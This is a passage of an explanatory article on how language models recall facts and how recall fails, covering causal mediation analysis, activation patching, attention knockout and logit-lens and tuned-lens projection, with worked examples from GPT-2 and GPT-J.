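# Locating Failures of Factual Recall in Language Models with Causal Mediation Analysis and Embedding-Space Projection

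## How does a language model recall a fact, and how can recall fail?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It stores facts in its parameters, not in a separate database. These parameters are numbers that were adjusted during training as the network learned to predict a very large body of text. Factual recall is the process by which the network uses its parameters to answer a question about a fact. When the answer is wrong, the network may never have stored the fact during training, or it may have stored the fact but failed to use it.

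In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often each case occurs, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the missing name after reading the source passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which gave the object and asked for the subject. The GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out intermediate reasoning. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since about a hundred words of context make the storage test lenient and requiring all four answers to be correct makes the knowledge test strict. Even so, most of these models' errors seem to involve facts they had stored.

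Researchers mainly use two methods to see what went wrong inside the network. Causal mediation analysis swaps internal states between runs of the model and measures how the answer changes. Embedding-space projection converts internal states into scores over the model's vocabulary. Both require some familiarity with the network's parts.

### One prompt, followed through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) illustrated their experiments in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should continue with "Seattle". They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. It is a decoder-only transformer, which means it processes text from left to right and predicts what comes next.

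The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text in its vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. The prompt in Meng and colleagues' diagram has seven tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. "Needle" is split into two tokens, neither of which means much alone. The model then gives each token a vector, called its embedding, which also encodes the token's position in the prompt. Each layer revises this vector in turn, and the vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. With seven tokens and 48 layers, there are 336 hidden states, and a researcher can read or overwrite any of them.

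At every token position, each layer performs the same update:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and h(l−1) is the state after the previous layer. a(l) is the output of the layer's attention module, and m(l) is the output of its MLP, the feed-forward module. Each module only adds to the state, so the final state at a position is the embedding plus the outputs of all 48 attention modules and 48 MLPs at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, where each module reads from the stream and adds a result that stays there unless a later module cancels it.

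The attention term a(l) is a sum of the outputs of attention heads. A head at one position assigns weights to that position and earlier ones, mixes their information according to those weights, and adds a transformed version of the mix to its own position's stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that where a head attends and what it copies are separable, because different matrices control them. A head can therefore attend to the right position and still copy the wrong information.

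The MLP computes m(l) at each position using only that position's hidden state. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Meng and colleagues treat this as a lookup in which the input acts as a key that identifies the subject, and the second matrix returns an associated value. In GPT-2, the MLP's input is the hidden state after attention has added to it. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model used in many of the same experiments, runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its MLP takes only h(l−1) as input.

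After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It normalises the final hidden state and takes the dot product of the result with each vector, which gives one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model predicts a next token this way at all seven positions, but only the prediction at "downtown" supplies the answer.

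### The end of the subject and the end of the prompt

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The prompt expresses the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the object. Two of the prompt's seven token positions matter most for this.

One position is the last subject token, "le", which is the only subject token that can draw on the whole name. This is because a transformer of this kind has a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. At "Space", the next word could still be "Shuttle" or "Station".

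The mask has another consequence, and much of the theory of recall rests on it. The hidden states at "le" cannot depend on "is in downtown", because those words come later. They are exactly the same vectors if the prompt continues "opened to the public in the year". So when the network processes the subject's name in this sentence, it cannot be looking up the location in particular. The most it can do is gather material about the Space Needle that might turn out to be useful. (Word order matters here. In a prompt that puts the relation before the subject, the state at the last subject token can depend on both.)

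The other position is the last prompt token, "downtown", where the model predicts its answer. By this point both the subject and the relation are available, and some part of the network has to combine them.

Information the model has gathered at "le" can reach "downtown" only through attention, because each position has its own residual stream and the MLPs work on one position at a time. The transfer can be indirect, since a head at "is" or "in" could pick up information that a head in a later layer moves to "downtown". Because every route uses attention, we can block attention between positions and observe the result.

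The last subject token is a good default place to look, but Meng and colleagues show cases in which an earlier token matters most. For the maker of Windows Media Player, that token is "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it is "Mitsubishi". When GPT-2 XL completes a sentence about where Madame de Montesson died, it depends mostly on "Madame", so it seems to be inferring the place from a French title more than recalling a fact about her.

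### Unenriched, unextracted or never learned

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed an account of recall that fits this architecture, based on correct answers by GPT-2 and GPT-J. In the first stage, called enrichment, early and middle layers add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the last subject token, mainly through the MLPs. Information about the relation moves to the last prompt token. In the second stage, called extraction, attention heads in later layers select the attribute that fits the relation and carry it to that token. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) extended this account to wrong answers by postulating that a model gets a fact wrong if either stage fails.

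Two invented answers to the Space Needle prompt show the difference between enrichment and extraction failures. Suppose a model answers "Chicago" because of an enrichment failure. As it processed "Space Needle", the model activated associations with towers, needles and perhaps rockets, but "Seattle" didn't become prominent at any layer, so the model gave a city that often follows "downtown". Suppose another model answers "Washington" because of an extraction failure. Its processing of the subject did activate Seattle, along with the World's Fair, the year 1962 and the state of Washington, but the later layers selected the wrong item.

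Either failure can produce the same wrong answer. A model with no useful information about the tower could equally output "Washington" because it is a big American city. The failures differ in whether the right object was prominent when the model processed the subject, which can be determined only from the hidden states.

In a single run, a fact that training never stored looks the same as an enrichment failure. "Seattle" will not become prominent at "le" if the parameters contain no link between the Space Needle and Seattle, or if the link exists but this run did not trigger it. Yu and colleagues tend to conflate the two cases when they describe enrichment failures as a lack of knowledge about the subject. Calling a fact "missing" is a claim about the parameters, and so about every prompt anyone might try, while calling it "unenriched" describes one run on one prompt. To show that a fact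 was stored, a researcher has to find another prompt that brings it out. Showing that it was never stored is much harder, because an untried prompt might still bring it out, however many others have failed.

Accuracy scores cannot distinguish the three cases. A benchmark records only whether an answer matches the key, so it marks "Chicago" wrong whether the model never learned the fact or learned it but failed at enrichment, and it scores "Washington" from a failed extraction the same way. Calderon and colleagues note that missing facts call for more training data or a larger model, whereas facts that are stored but out of reach call for changes in later training or in how the model works through the question.

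### The prompts and the scoring

Most of the experiments draw on two collections of prompts. One is ParaRel, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* to test whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. For example, "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" should both lead to Showtime. ParaRel contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, between eight and nine per relation on average. Its subject-relation-object triples come from a dataset that aligns the Wikidata knowledge base with Wikipedia abstracts. Most of the relations allow only one correct object per subject.

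ParaRel words each fact in several ways, which gives a first indication of how much accuracy measured with a single wording can miss. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large, an older model that fills in blanks, named the right object for 48.1% of facts with one standard pattern per relation, and for 65.7% when success with any of the patterns counted. Some of the difference is luck, because the model chose from a closed list of objects and had several attempts, but it did get many facts right under one wording that it got wrong under another. For left-to-right models, researchers keep only the patterns that end where the object belongs. Yu and colleagues obtained about 80,000 queries this way.

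Meng and colleagues derived CounterFact from ParaRel to test whether they could edit facts in a model. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true triple with a false object that the edit should substitute for the true one. Each record also has paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects that the edit should not affect. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris should not move the Louvre. Researchers studying recall use only the true triples and keep the prompts that the model completes correctly. Geva and colleagues kept 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

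That filter ensures that the model's answer is correct, but not that the model recalled it. A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" just because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 GPT-2 prompts and judged that 510 probably rest on shortcuts like this. Using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a fact appeared in training, they also found 365 prompts with subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact. Both figures are estimates, but if they are roughly right, an average over the whole set mixes recall with a good deal of educated guessing.

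Researchers usually score only the first token of the answer. Geva and colleagues accept "Wash" where the full answer is "Washington", and Yu and colleagues count an answer as wrong when the most probable capitalised token does not begin the true object's name. This convention is practical because both methods work on a single prediction at a single position. However, a model that would go on to write "San Diego" gets credit when the correct answer is "San Francisco", because both names begin with "San".

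*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the first token of the right answer ranks near the top at a later layer when the answer is longer than one token. In Llama3-8B, this first happened at layer 20 for one-token answers and layer 25 for longer ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the layers were 15 and 25. The model may have to plan the rest of a longer name, or the longer answers may be rarer names, which tokenisers tend to split into more pieces. Either way, a right answer that appears at a late layer is not necessarily a sign of faulty recall.

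There is better evidence that answers go wrong at the first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the correct first token and let them continue. On English questions with answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token made every model worse. However, a correct first token gives away part of the answer, so a corrected answer does not prove that the model had stored the fact.

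Causal mediation analysis tests whether changing a hidden state changes the model's answer, while embedding-space projection shows which tokens the state favours. The two methods can give slightly different results, as in an example from Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), whose browser tool *PatchLens* lets non-experts run both. They took the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and projected it onto the vocabulary, where "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. When they put the same state into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

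## How does causal mediation analysis find the parts that matter?

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics, where researchers use it to work out how a cause produces its effect. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explained it with a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may help or hinder their recovery. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. Comparing treated with untreated patients gives the total effect, which combines both routes.

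The direct effect is easy to define: give the drug and hold the amount of aspirin fixed. The indirect effect had been a puzzle, because nothing that a researcher could hold fixed would switch off the drug's direct action. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin that they would have taken if they had received it. Any change in recovery must then come through the aspirin. As a formula, this is

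indirect effect = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

Here Y is the outcome, x* is the reference condition (no drug), x is the treatment, and Z(x) is the value the mediator would take under treatment. E is the average over patients.

This is hard to measure in people because a doctor has to give someone the drug to learn how much aspirin they take with it, and then they are no longer an untreated patient. This problem doesn't arise with a neural network, because a researcher can run it on two inputs, save an internal value from one run and insert it into the other.

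Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this method to study gender bias, mostly in GPT-2 models. Their mediators were attention heads and neurons, where a neuron is a single number within a hidden state. In their worked example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word and kept the neuron at its "nurse" value. The conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), gives as its motivation that many earlier methods could measure whether a hidden state contains some information but not whether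 the model uses it.

Components' indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, so an indirect effect can't be read as a component's share of the total. Pearl showed that direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect in linear models, but transformers aren't linear. When Vig and colleagues patched the neurons of GPT-2 XL one at a time, the effects summed to 2.9 on their scale, compared with 225.2 when they patched all the neurons together. For attention heads, the sums were within about 11% of the joint effect.

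### Three runs of one prompt

Meng and colleagues adapted the method to facts and called their version causal tracing. In Pearl's terms, a damaged prompt is the reference condition, the intact prompt is the treatment, and a hidden state is the mediator. The procedure needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown". The experimenter saves every hidden state and records the probability of "Seattle".
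2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (Space, Need, le) before the first layer. The other tokens keep their normal embeddings. The model now has little idea which subject the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the corrupted-with-restoration run, the subject has the same noise, but at one token and one layer the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture.

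If o is the correct object, P(o) its probability in the clean run and P*(o) its probability in the corrupted run, then

TE = P(o) − P*(o)

IE = P*,restored(o) − P*(o)

TE is the total effect of the corruption, and IE is the indirect effect of the restored state.

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, and restoring the layer-15 state at "le" raises the corrupted run's probability to 0.35. The total effect is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, so restoring this one state recovers half of the probability lost to the noise. If restoring the layer-16 state at the same token also recovers half, the two effects can't be added together to account for the full loss. The layer-16 state is the layer-15 state plus whatever layer 16 added, so the two states contain largely the same information.

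Repeating the third run for each of the 336 hidden states gives a map of effects by token and layer. We know some of these effects in advance, so the others are more interesting. "The" comes before the subject, so the noise can't reach its hidden states, and restoring them has no effect. Restoring the final state at "downtown" brings back the clean prediction exactly, because the model computes its answer from that state alone.

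Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The noise cut the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%. They averaged the indirect effects over all the prompts to get the average indirect effect (AIE). Averaging can blur different cases together. If one fact depends on the first token of a name and another depends on the last, both peaks will be weaker in the average. Meng and colleagues also considered the direct effect, but found it noisy and uninformative.

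### Choosing the corruption, the score and the patch

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Every form requires the experimenter to make several choices that can change which parts of the model appear to matter, so two studies of the same model may disagree.

The most basic decision is how to corrupt the prompt. Noise is convenient because it works on any subject and requires no second prompt, but it has to be strong. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. They found that with a third as much noise, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was too small to measure effects. The alternative is to swap the subject for a similar one, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend swapping where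 possible, because the model then processes an ordinary sentence instead of vectors unlike any in its training. However, swapping requires pairs of subjects with the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt corresponds to a position in the other. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 such pairs of factual prompts.

Swapping the subject also allows another score, because the new subject has its own correct object. Meng and colleagues scored each run by the probability of the original correct object. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of that object minus the logit of the object that fits the swapped subject. Suppose the corrupted prompt replaces a landmark in Seattle with one in Rome. "Seattle" is 5 logits above "Rome" in the clean run, 3 below it in the corrupted run and 1 above it after patching. The patch has recovered 4 of the 8 logits lost to the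 corruption, so its normalised effect is 0.5.

The argument for measuring effects in logits is that a transformer's modules add vectors to the residual stream, and these additions translate fairly directly into additions to the logits. The same addition to a logit can change the probability by very different amounts, depending on where the probability started. If a module raises the logit of "Seattle" by 2 and leaves the others alone, it multiplies the odds of "Seattle" by about 7.4, which takes the probability from 1% to 7%, or from 30% to 76%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that probabilities therefore exaggerate effects near the point where the answer becomes likely and hide much of what happens elsewhere. Probabilities also can't fall below zero. If the corrupted run gives the correct object a probability of 3%, a component that works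 against the correct answer can lower it by at most 3 points, which is easy to overlook.

Logit difference has a weakness of its own. It rises when the correct answer gains and also when the wrong answer loses, so a patch that merely breaks the model can look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each logit separately. A component that raises the logits of all city names equally cancels out of the difference, which is an advantage for someone who wants to know why the model chose Seattle over Rome and a drawback for someone who wants to know why it named a city at all. (Some studies use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run and so registers both kinds of change.)

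Researchers can patch either a hidden state or a module's output. A hidden state is a running sum, so restoring the layer-15 state at "le" restores everything the attention modules and MLPs had written there up to that point. The effects are large, but they provide little evidence about which module was responsible. Restoring one module's output is more specific, but Meng and colleagues found that a single MLP or attention output generally made almost no difference. They therefore restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at once and plotted the result near the middle of the window. A value plotted at layer 17 describes the joint effect of layers 13 to 22 and may not describe any of them individually. Zhang and Nanda note that a window's effect can exceed the sum of its layers' individual effects, either because the layers perform one computation together or because patching them all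 keeps corrupted information from entering in between. They suggest trying single layers first.

Researchers can also patch smaller units, down to single neurons. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues survey these options in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) and point out that the features a model uses need not correspond to individual neurons. If a model represents a city as a combination of many neurons, patching them one by one may not reveal this.

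An experimenter can also limit the paths through which a restored state affects the output. Pearl defined path-specific effects for this purpose, and Meng and colleagues applied them to MLPs. They restored the hidden state at one token while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. If restoring the state recovers the answer only when those MLPs are not frozen, the recovery depends on their processing the restored state.

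### Restoring and damaging

Causal tracing restores clean states in a corrupted run, which is called denoising. The opposite experiment, noising, starts from a clean run and replaces one state with its corrupted counterpart to see whether the model still gives the same answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that denoising and noising can give different results.

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can each bring "Seattle" to the last prompt token, and the model answers correctly if at least one of them does (a logical OR). In the corrupted run both heads fail, and restoring either one brings the answer back. In the clean run, damaging either head alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the answer. An experimenter who only damaged components one at a time would conclude that neither head matters.

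Now suppose that A carries information from "Space", B carries information from "Needle", and the model needs both to recognise the tower (an AND). Damaging either one in the clean run ruins the answer, but restoring only one in the corrupted run doesn't recover it, because the other's contribution is still corrupted. In this case, an experimenter who only restores components would miss both.

| How A and B combine | Restore A in the corrupted run | Damage A in the clean run |
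|---|---|---|
| A OR B | The answer returns | The answer survives |
| A AND B | The answer stays wrong | The answer is lost |

Restoring a component therefore tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, and damaging it tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. "Sufficient" here means sufficient when combined with everything the corruption left intact, including the words "is in downtown".

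In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin, so the cure requires both (a logical AND). Pearl notes that the natural direct effect is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin without the treatment, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment cures the patient. Similarly, a causal trace can show no effect for a component that the model needs.

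One remedy is to run both experiments. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the two results to sort connections, and adds a third arrangement in which the components' contributions add up. Connections that only restoring detects belong to an OR, those that only damaging detects belong to an AND, and those that both detect are additive. The sorting works only if the two experiments are about equally strict, because otherwise additive connections end up in the wrong group. In the language models tested, ORs typically joined backup routes for the same function, while ANDs often joined different functions that a task needs together.

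Backups are common enough to matter in practice. Some attention heads do little until another head fails, then take over much of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that this makes up for about 70% of the loss. Damaging the original head then shows less than a third of its real contribution, so its effect is often still visible but easy to underestimate.

Mueller (2024) also points out, in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, that A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. It doesn't follow that the hiker survives because of the boulder. Similarly, experiments might show that an early MLP affects a later attention head and that this head affects the answer, even though the MLP has no effect on the answer. Mueller expects this to happen often in neural networks, because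 they have so many parallel routes, unless the middle link is a bottleneck such as an entire residual-stream state. To find out whether the MLP affects the answer, researchers have to patch the MLP and check the answer itself.

### Blocking attention between tokens

Patching shows which states affect the answer, but not when their contents move to the position that produces it. To find out, Geva and colleagues devised attention knockout, which cuts the attention link between two token positions and leaves everything else in place.

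An attention head computes a score for each position it can attend to and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. To stop "downtown" from attending to "le", the experimenter sets that score to minus infinity in every head of the chosen layer. The weight on "le" becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still one. Geva and colleagues block a window of layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and slide the window through the network. At each step they record the relative change in the probability of the model's answer. If blocking attention to the subject's tokens around layer 30 lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.60 to 0.45, the relative change is a 25% drop.

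The causal mask makes this a fairly clean experiment. Earlier positions never receive information from "downtown", so blocking what "downtown" attends to leaves every state at the subject unchanged. It changes only the last position's access to whatever information those states hold about the Space Needle. Geva and colleagues contrast this with causal tracing, which identifies states whose clean versions restore the answer. For instance, patching the state at "le" in layer 10 might restore the answer, even though "downtown" doesn't take any information from that token until layer 30.

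Knockout damages a clean run, so it tests necessity and has trouble when either of two paths is enough. If heads copy the same information at layer 20 and again at layer 35, a nine-layer window can block only one of these transfers at a time, and the model may still answer correctly in both cases. Even when "downtown" is blocked from attending to the subject, the subject's information can still reach it indirectly through "is" and "in". A small drop therefore doesn't prove that the subject's information was irrelevant, because it could have arrived at another layer or through another token.

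### What an indirect effect is relative to

Pearl measured every effect against a reference condition. In activation patching, that condition is the other prompt in the comparison, and the choice of prompt affects which parts of the model patching traces. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" traces the parts that handle the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation traces the parts that register the language. If both prompts name the Colosseum but one requires its city as the answer and the other its country, patching traces how the model selects which attribute to give.

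The method can't detect components that behave the same way on both prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal what distinguishes Merkel from Biden, but not which components make the model name a country, since these do the same work in both runs and swapping their states changes nothing. In the Space Needle prompt, adding noise to the subject leaves "downtown" intact. A component that uses "downtown" to favour city names may behave identically in the clean and corrupted runs, and would then have an indirect effect of zero even if the model needs it to answer correctly. Replacing the Space Needle with another Seattle landmark would be even worse, because the answer would stay the same and the total effect would be almost zero.

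The choice of contrast matters for telling the two kinds of recall failure apart. Comparing prompts with different subjects is suited to finding where the model's information about the subject affects its answer. Finding how the model selects one attribute over another requires comparing prompts that have the same subject but different relations.

An indirect effect also measures the influence of a state that the model recomputes in every run, so it doesn't show which parameters store a fact. Suppose that restoring the output of a middle-layer MLP at "le" brings back "Seattle". The output evidently carries something that the answer depends on. But the MLP computed this output from a clean input, which may already have contained the link to Seattle. In that case, earlier layers retrieved the link, and this MLP only strengthened it or put it into a more usable form. Restoring the output would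 have the same effect if the MLP's own weights stored the link.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated storage as a separate hypothesis. After tracing recall to middle-layer MLPs, they tested whether rewriting the weights of one such MLP would make the model give a new object for the same subject. Unlike patching, this changes the model's parameters. The test also leaves some doubt, because rewriting a layer might add a new fact even if the old one was stored elsewhere.

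## What does embedding-space projection read from a hidden state, and what does it miss?

Activation patching can show that the layer-15 state at "le" matters for the answer "Seattle", but not what the state contains. Embedding-space projection partly reveals the contents by scoring every token in the vocabulary against the state.

The best-known version of embedding-space projection is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It needs no labels or training. The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a hidden state. The research group Bau Lab points out in a course chapter that each probe needs a predefined set of labels, such as parts of speech, and that its results may not reflect how the model works on its original task.

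### Reading a state as a prediction

For a hidden state z, the logit lens computes

p = softmax(E · LayerNorm(z))

LayerNorm, the model's final normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each coordinate by a learned amount. E is the unembedding matrix. The lens applies the model's last steps early, so it returns what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. At the last layer, it returns the model's actual prediction.

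Training only requires the final hidden state to be readable, so projecting an earlier one isn't guaranteed to give a sensible reading. It often does because every layer adds to the same running sum, which makes an intermediate state a partial version of the final one. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) measured the layer at which the eventual top token takes first place and keeps it. In a 24-layer GPT-2, this was the last layer for 34% of 10,000 examples and an earlier layer for the rest. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reported a similar figure of 39% for 12-layer models, in which the final answer took the lead at layer 9 on average.

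A model with two dimensions and three tokens is small enough to work through by hand. Its unembedding vectors are Paris = (1, 0), Rome = (0, 1) and January = (−1, −1). Without normalisation, each token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's unembedding vector.

| State | Logits (Paris, Rome, January) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, −3 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 |
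| (4, 2) | 4, 2, −6 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00004 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, −3 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.005 |

Researchers report logits, ranks or probabilities, which can give different impressions of the same hidden state. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. Doubling the state from (2, 1) to (4, 2) raises the probability of Paris but keeps the tokens in the same order. Ranks are unaffected by such changes of scale, but they don't show how far the first token leads. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, an object ranked 200th may have a negligible probability and still be in the top 0.4%. For this reason, one rule for sorting recall errors depends only on whether the right object reaches the top 1%.

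The last row of the table shows how a reading can mislead. Suppose the state at some layer is (1, 2), and a later layer swaps the coordinates by adding (1, −1). The state becomes (2, 1) and the model answers "Paris", but the lens gives "Rome" when applied before the swap. The earlier state already held everything needed for the right answer, but with the coordinates in the opposite order.

The lens can also miss information completely. If the states had a third coordinate that was zero in all three token vectors, the states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) would have identical logits, even if a later layer depended on that coordinate. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so the full list of scores usually determines the vector. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) use this in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* to convert vectors into scores and back, but they note that nobody can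 read through a sorted list of 50,000 tokens. People look at the top 10 or 50, and a vector can carry useful information even when none of those tokens is recognisable.

### Projecting one module's output

Researchers can also project a single module's output to see which tokens that module favours. In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues justified this for MLPs with a property of matrix multiplication. If an MLP adds the output o to the state x, then, leaving normalisation aside,

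E(x + o) = Ex + Eo

The term Eo is the MLP's change to the logits. The MLP's output can be split further, because it is a weighted sum of the fixed vectors in the MLP's second matrix, with weights that depend on the input. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 of these vectors per layer. Each vector can be multiplied by the unembedding matrix separately to find its top tokens. For one vector, these included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

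To test how often such lists made sense, graduate students read the top 30 tokens for a sample of vectors and looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens. In GPT-2, about 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. For whole MLP outputs, 46% of the top tokens fitted a pattern, but most of these were punctuation or very common words. Without them, the figure was 11.8%, lower than for random vectors. This matters for recall studies that project whole MLP outputs, because a sum of thousands of vectors may look meaningless even when some of those vectors are interpretable.

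Geva and colleagues also tested whether a vector's top tokens indicate its effect on the model's output. They picked ten vectors whose top tokens looked polite or safe, such as "thanks" and "respectful", and strengthened them while the model continued prompts known to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

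Dar and colleagues extended projection to all of a model's parameters, which requires no prompt. For example, multiplying the matrices that control what an attention head copies by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a table with a row and a column for every token. A large entry means that attending to one token promotes the other. In one test, they trained GPT-2 further to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its parameters, which produced words expressing opinions about films. Because the parameters are the same for every prompt, an entry linking a landmark to its city would be some evidence that the model had stored the fact, even if it gave a wrong answer.

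Normalisation makes a single module's contribution harder to measure, because the model normalises the whole final state, so the effect of each module's output depends on the size of the full sum. Suppose that normalisation only divides a vector by its length, and that the first coordinate of the result gives the logit for Paris. If the final state is (3, 4), with length 5, and one MLP supplied (0.5, 0) of it, the MLP contributes 0.5/5 = 0.1 to the logit. Normalising the MLP's output by itself would divide it by its own length, 0.5, and give a logit of 1, which is ten times too large. A far smaller output in the same direction would also get 1. To measure contributions correctly, a researcher has to divide each output by the length of the full state.

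Omitting normalisation affects the order of the tokens less. Dar and colleagues leave it out because, they argue, it changes a vector's magnitude and not its direction. This is only approximately true, since normalisation also subtracts a mean and rescales each coordinate separately. When Geva and colleagues projected GPT-2's MLP vectors with and without normalisation, the two lists of 30 tokens shared about 23 tokens on average (an intersection over union of 64.5%). A token near the bottom of the list may therefore appear only because normalisation was applied or left out.

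Even with the right scale, a projection measures a component's contribution to the answer only at the position where the model predicts it. An MLP output at the subject token "le" can affect the logits at "downtown" only through attention heads, which transform what they copy. A head could discard a component that projects to "Seattle", or convert one that projects to nothing recognisable into one that projects to "Seattle". Projection at the subject therefore shows content, but testing whether the answer depends on that content requires patching or attention knockout.

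Subject states also mix facts about the subject with guesses about the next word. In their study of recall, Geva and colleagues projected GPT-2's layer-40 state for "Iron Man". Among the top tokens were "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark", but also "3" and "2", which look like the numbers of the sequels. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they found "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" along with "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A token can evidently rank high because it belongs to the same region or topic, without being a fact about the subject. (They measure the quality of such lists with an attributes rate, the share of the top 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject.)

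### Early layers and the tuned lens

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, where states differ most from the final one, and how many layers are affected depends on the model. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the top tokens made no sense before layer 21. They attribute the failure to representational drift, in which a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers, much like the swapped coordinates above.

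Their remedy, the tuned lens, translates each layer's states before projecting them:

tuned lens(z) = logit lens(Az + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, trained to make the reading at that layer match the model's final output as closely as possible. The model's own parameters stay fixed during this training. In the two-dimensional example, a matrix that swaps the coordinates would turn (1, 2) into (2, 1), and the lens would correctly give "Paris". Belrose and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more predictive and reliable than the logit lens.

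Training the lens also changes what its readings mean. A logit-lens reading is what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer, while a tuned-lens reading is the translator's estimate of the model's final prediction. Suppose an early hidden state represents only a tower in Washington State, and later layers work out that the city is Seattle. If the translator has learned that the first usually leads to the second, it can output "Seattle" before the model has identified the city. It could also give too little weight to information that the model represents at one layer but regularly discards later, which could make extraction failures harder to find. Belrose and colleagues report causal experiments in which the lens relied on features similar to those the model uses. This reduces the concern about the method as a whole, but any single reading could still be misleading.

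### Frequent tokens: the model's guess or the lens's?
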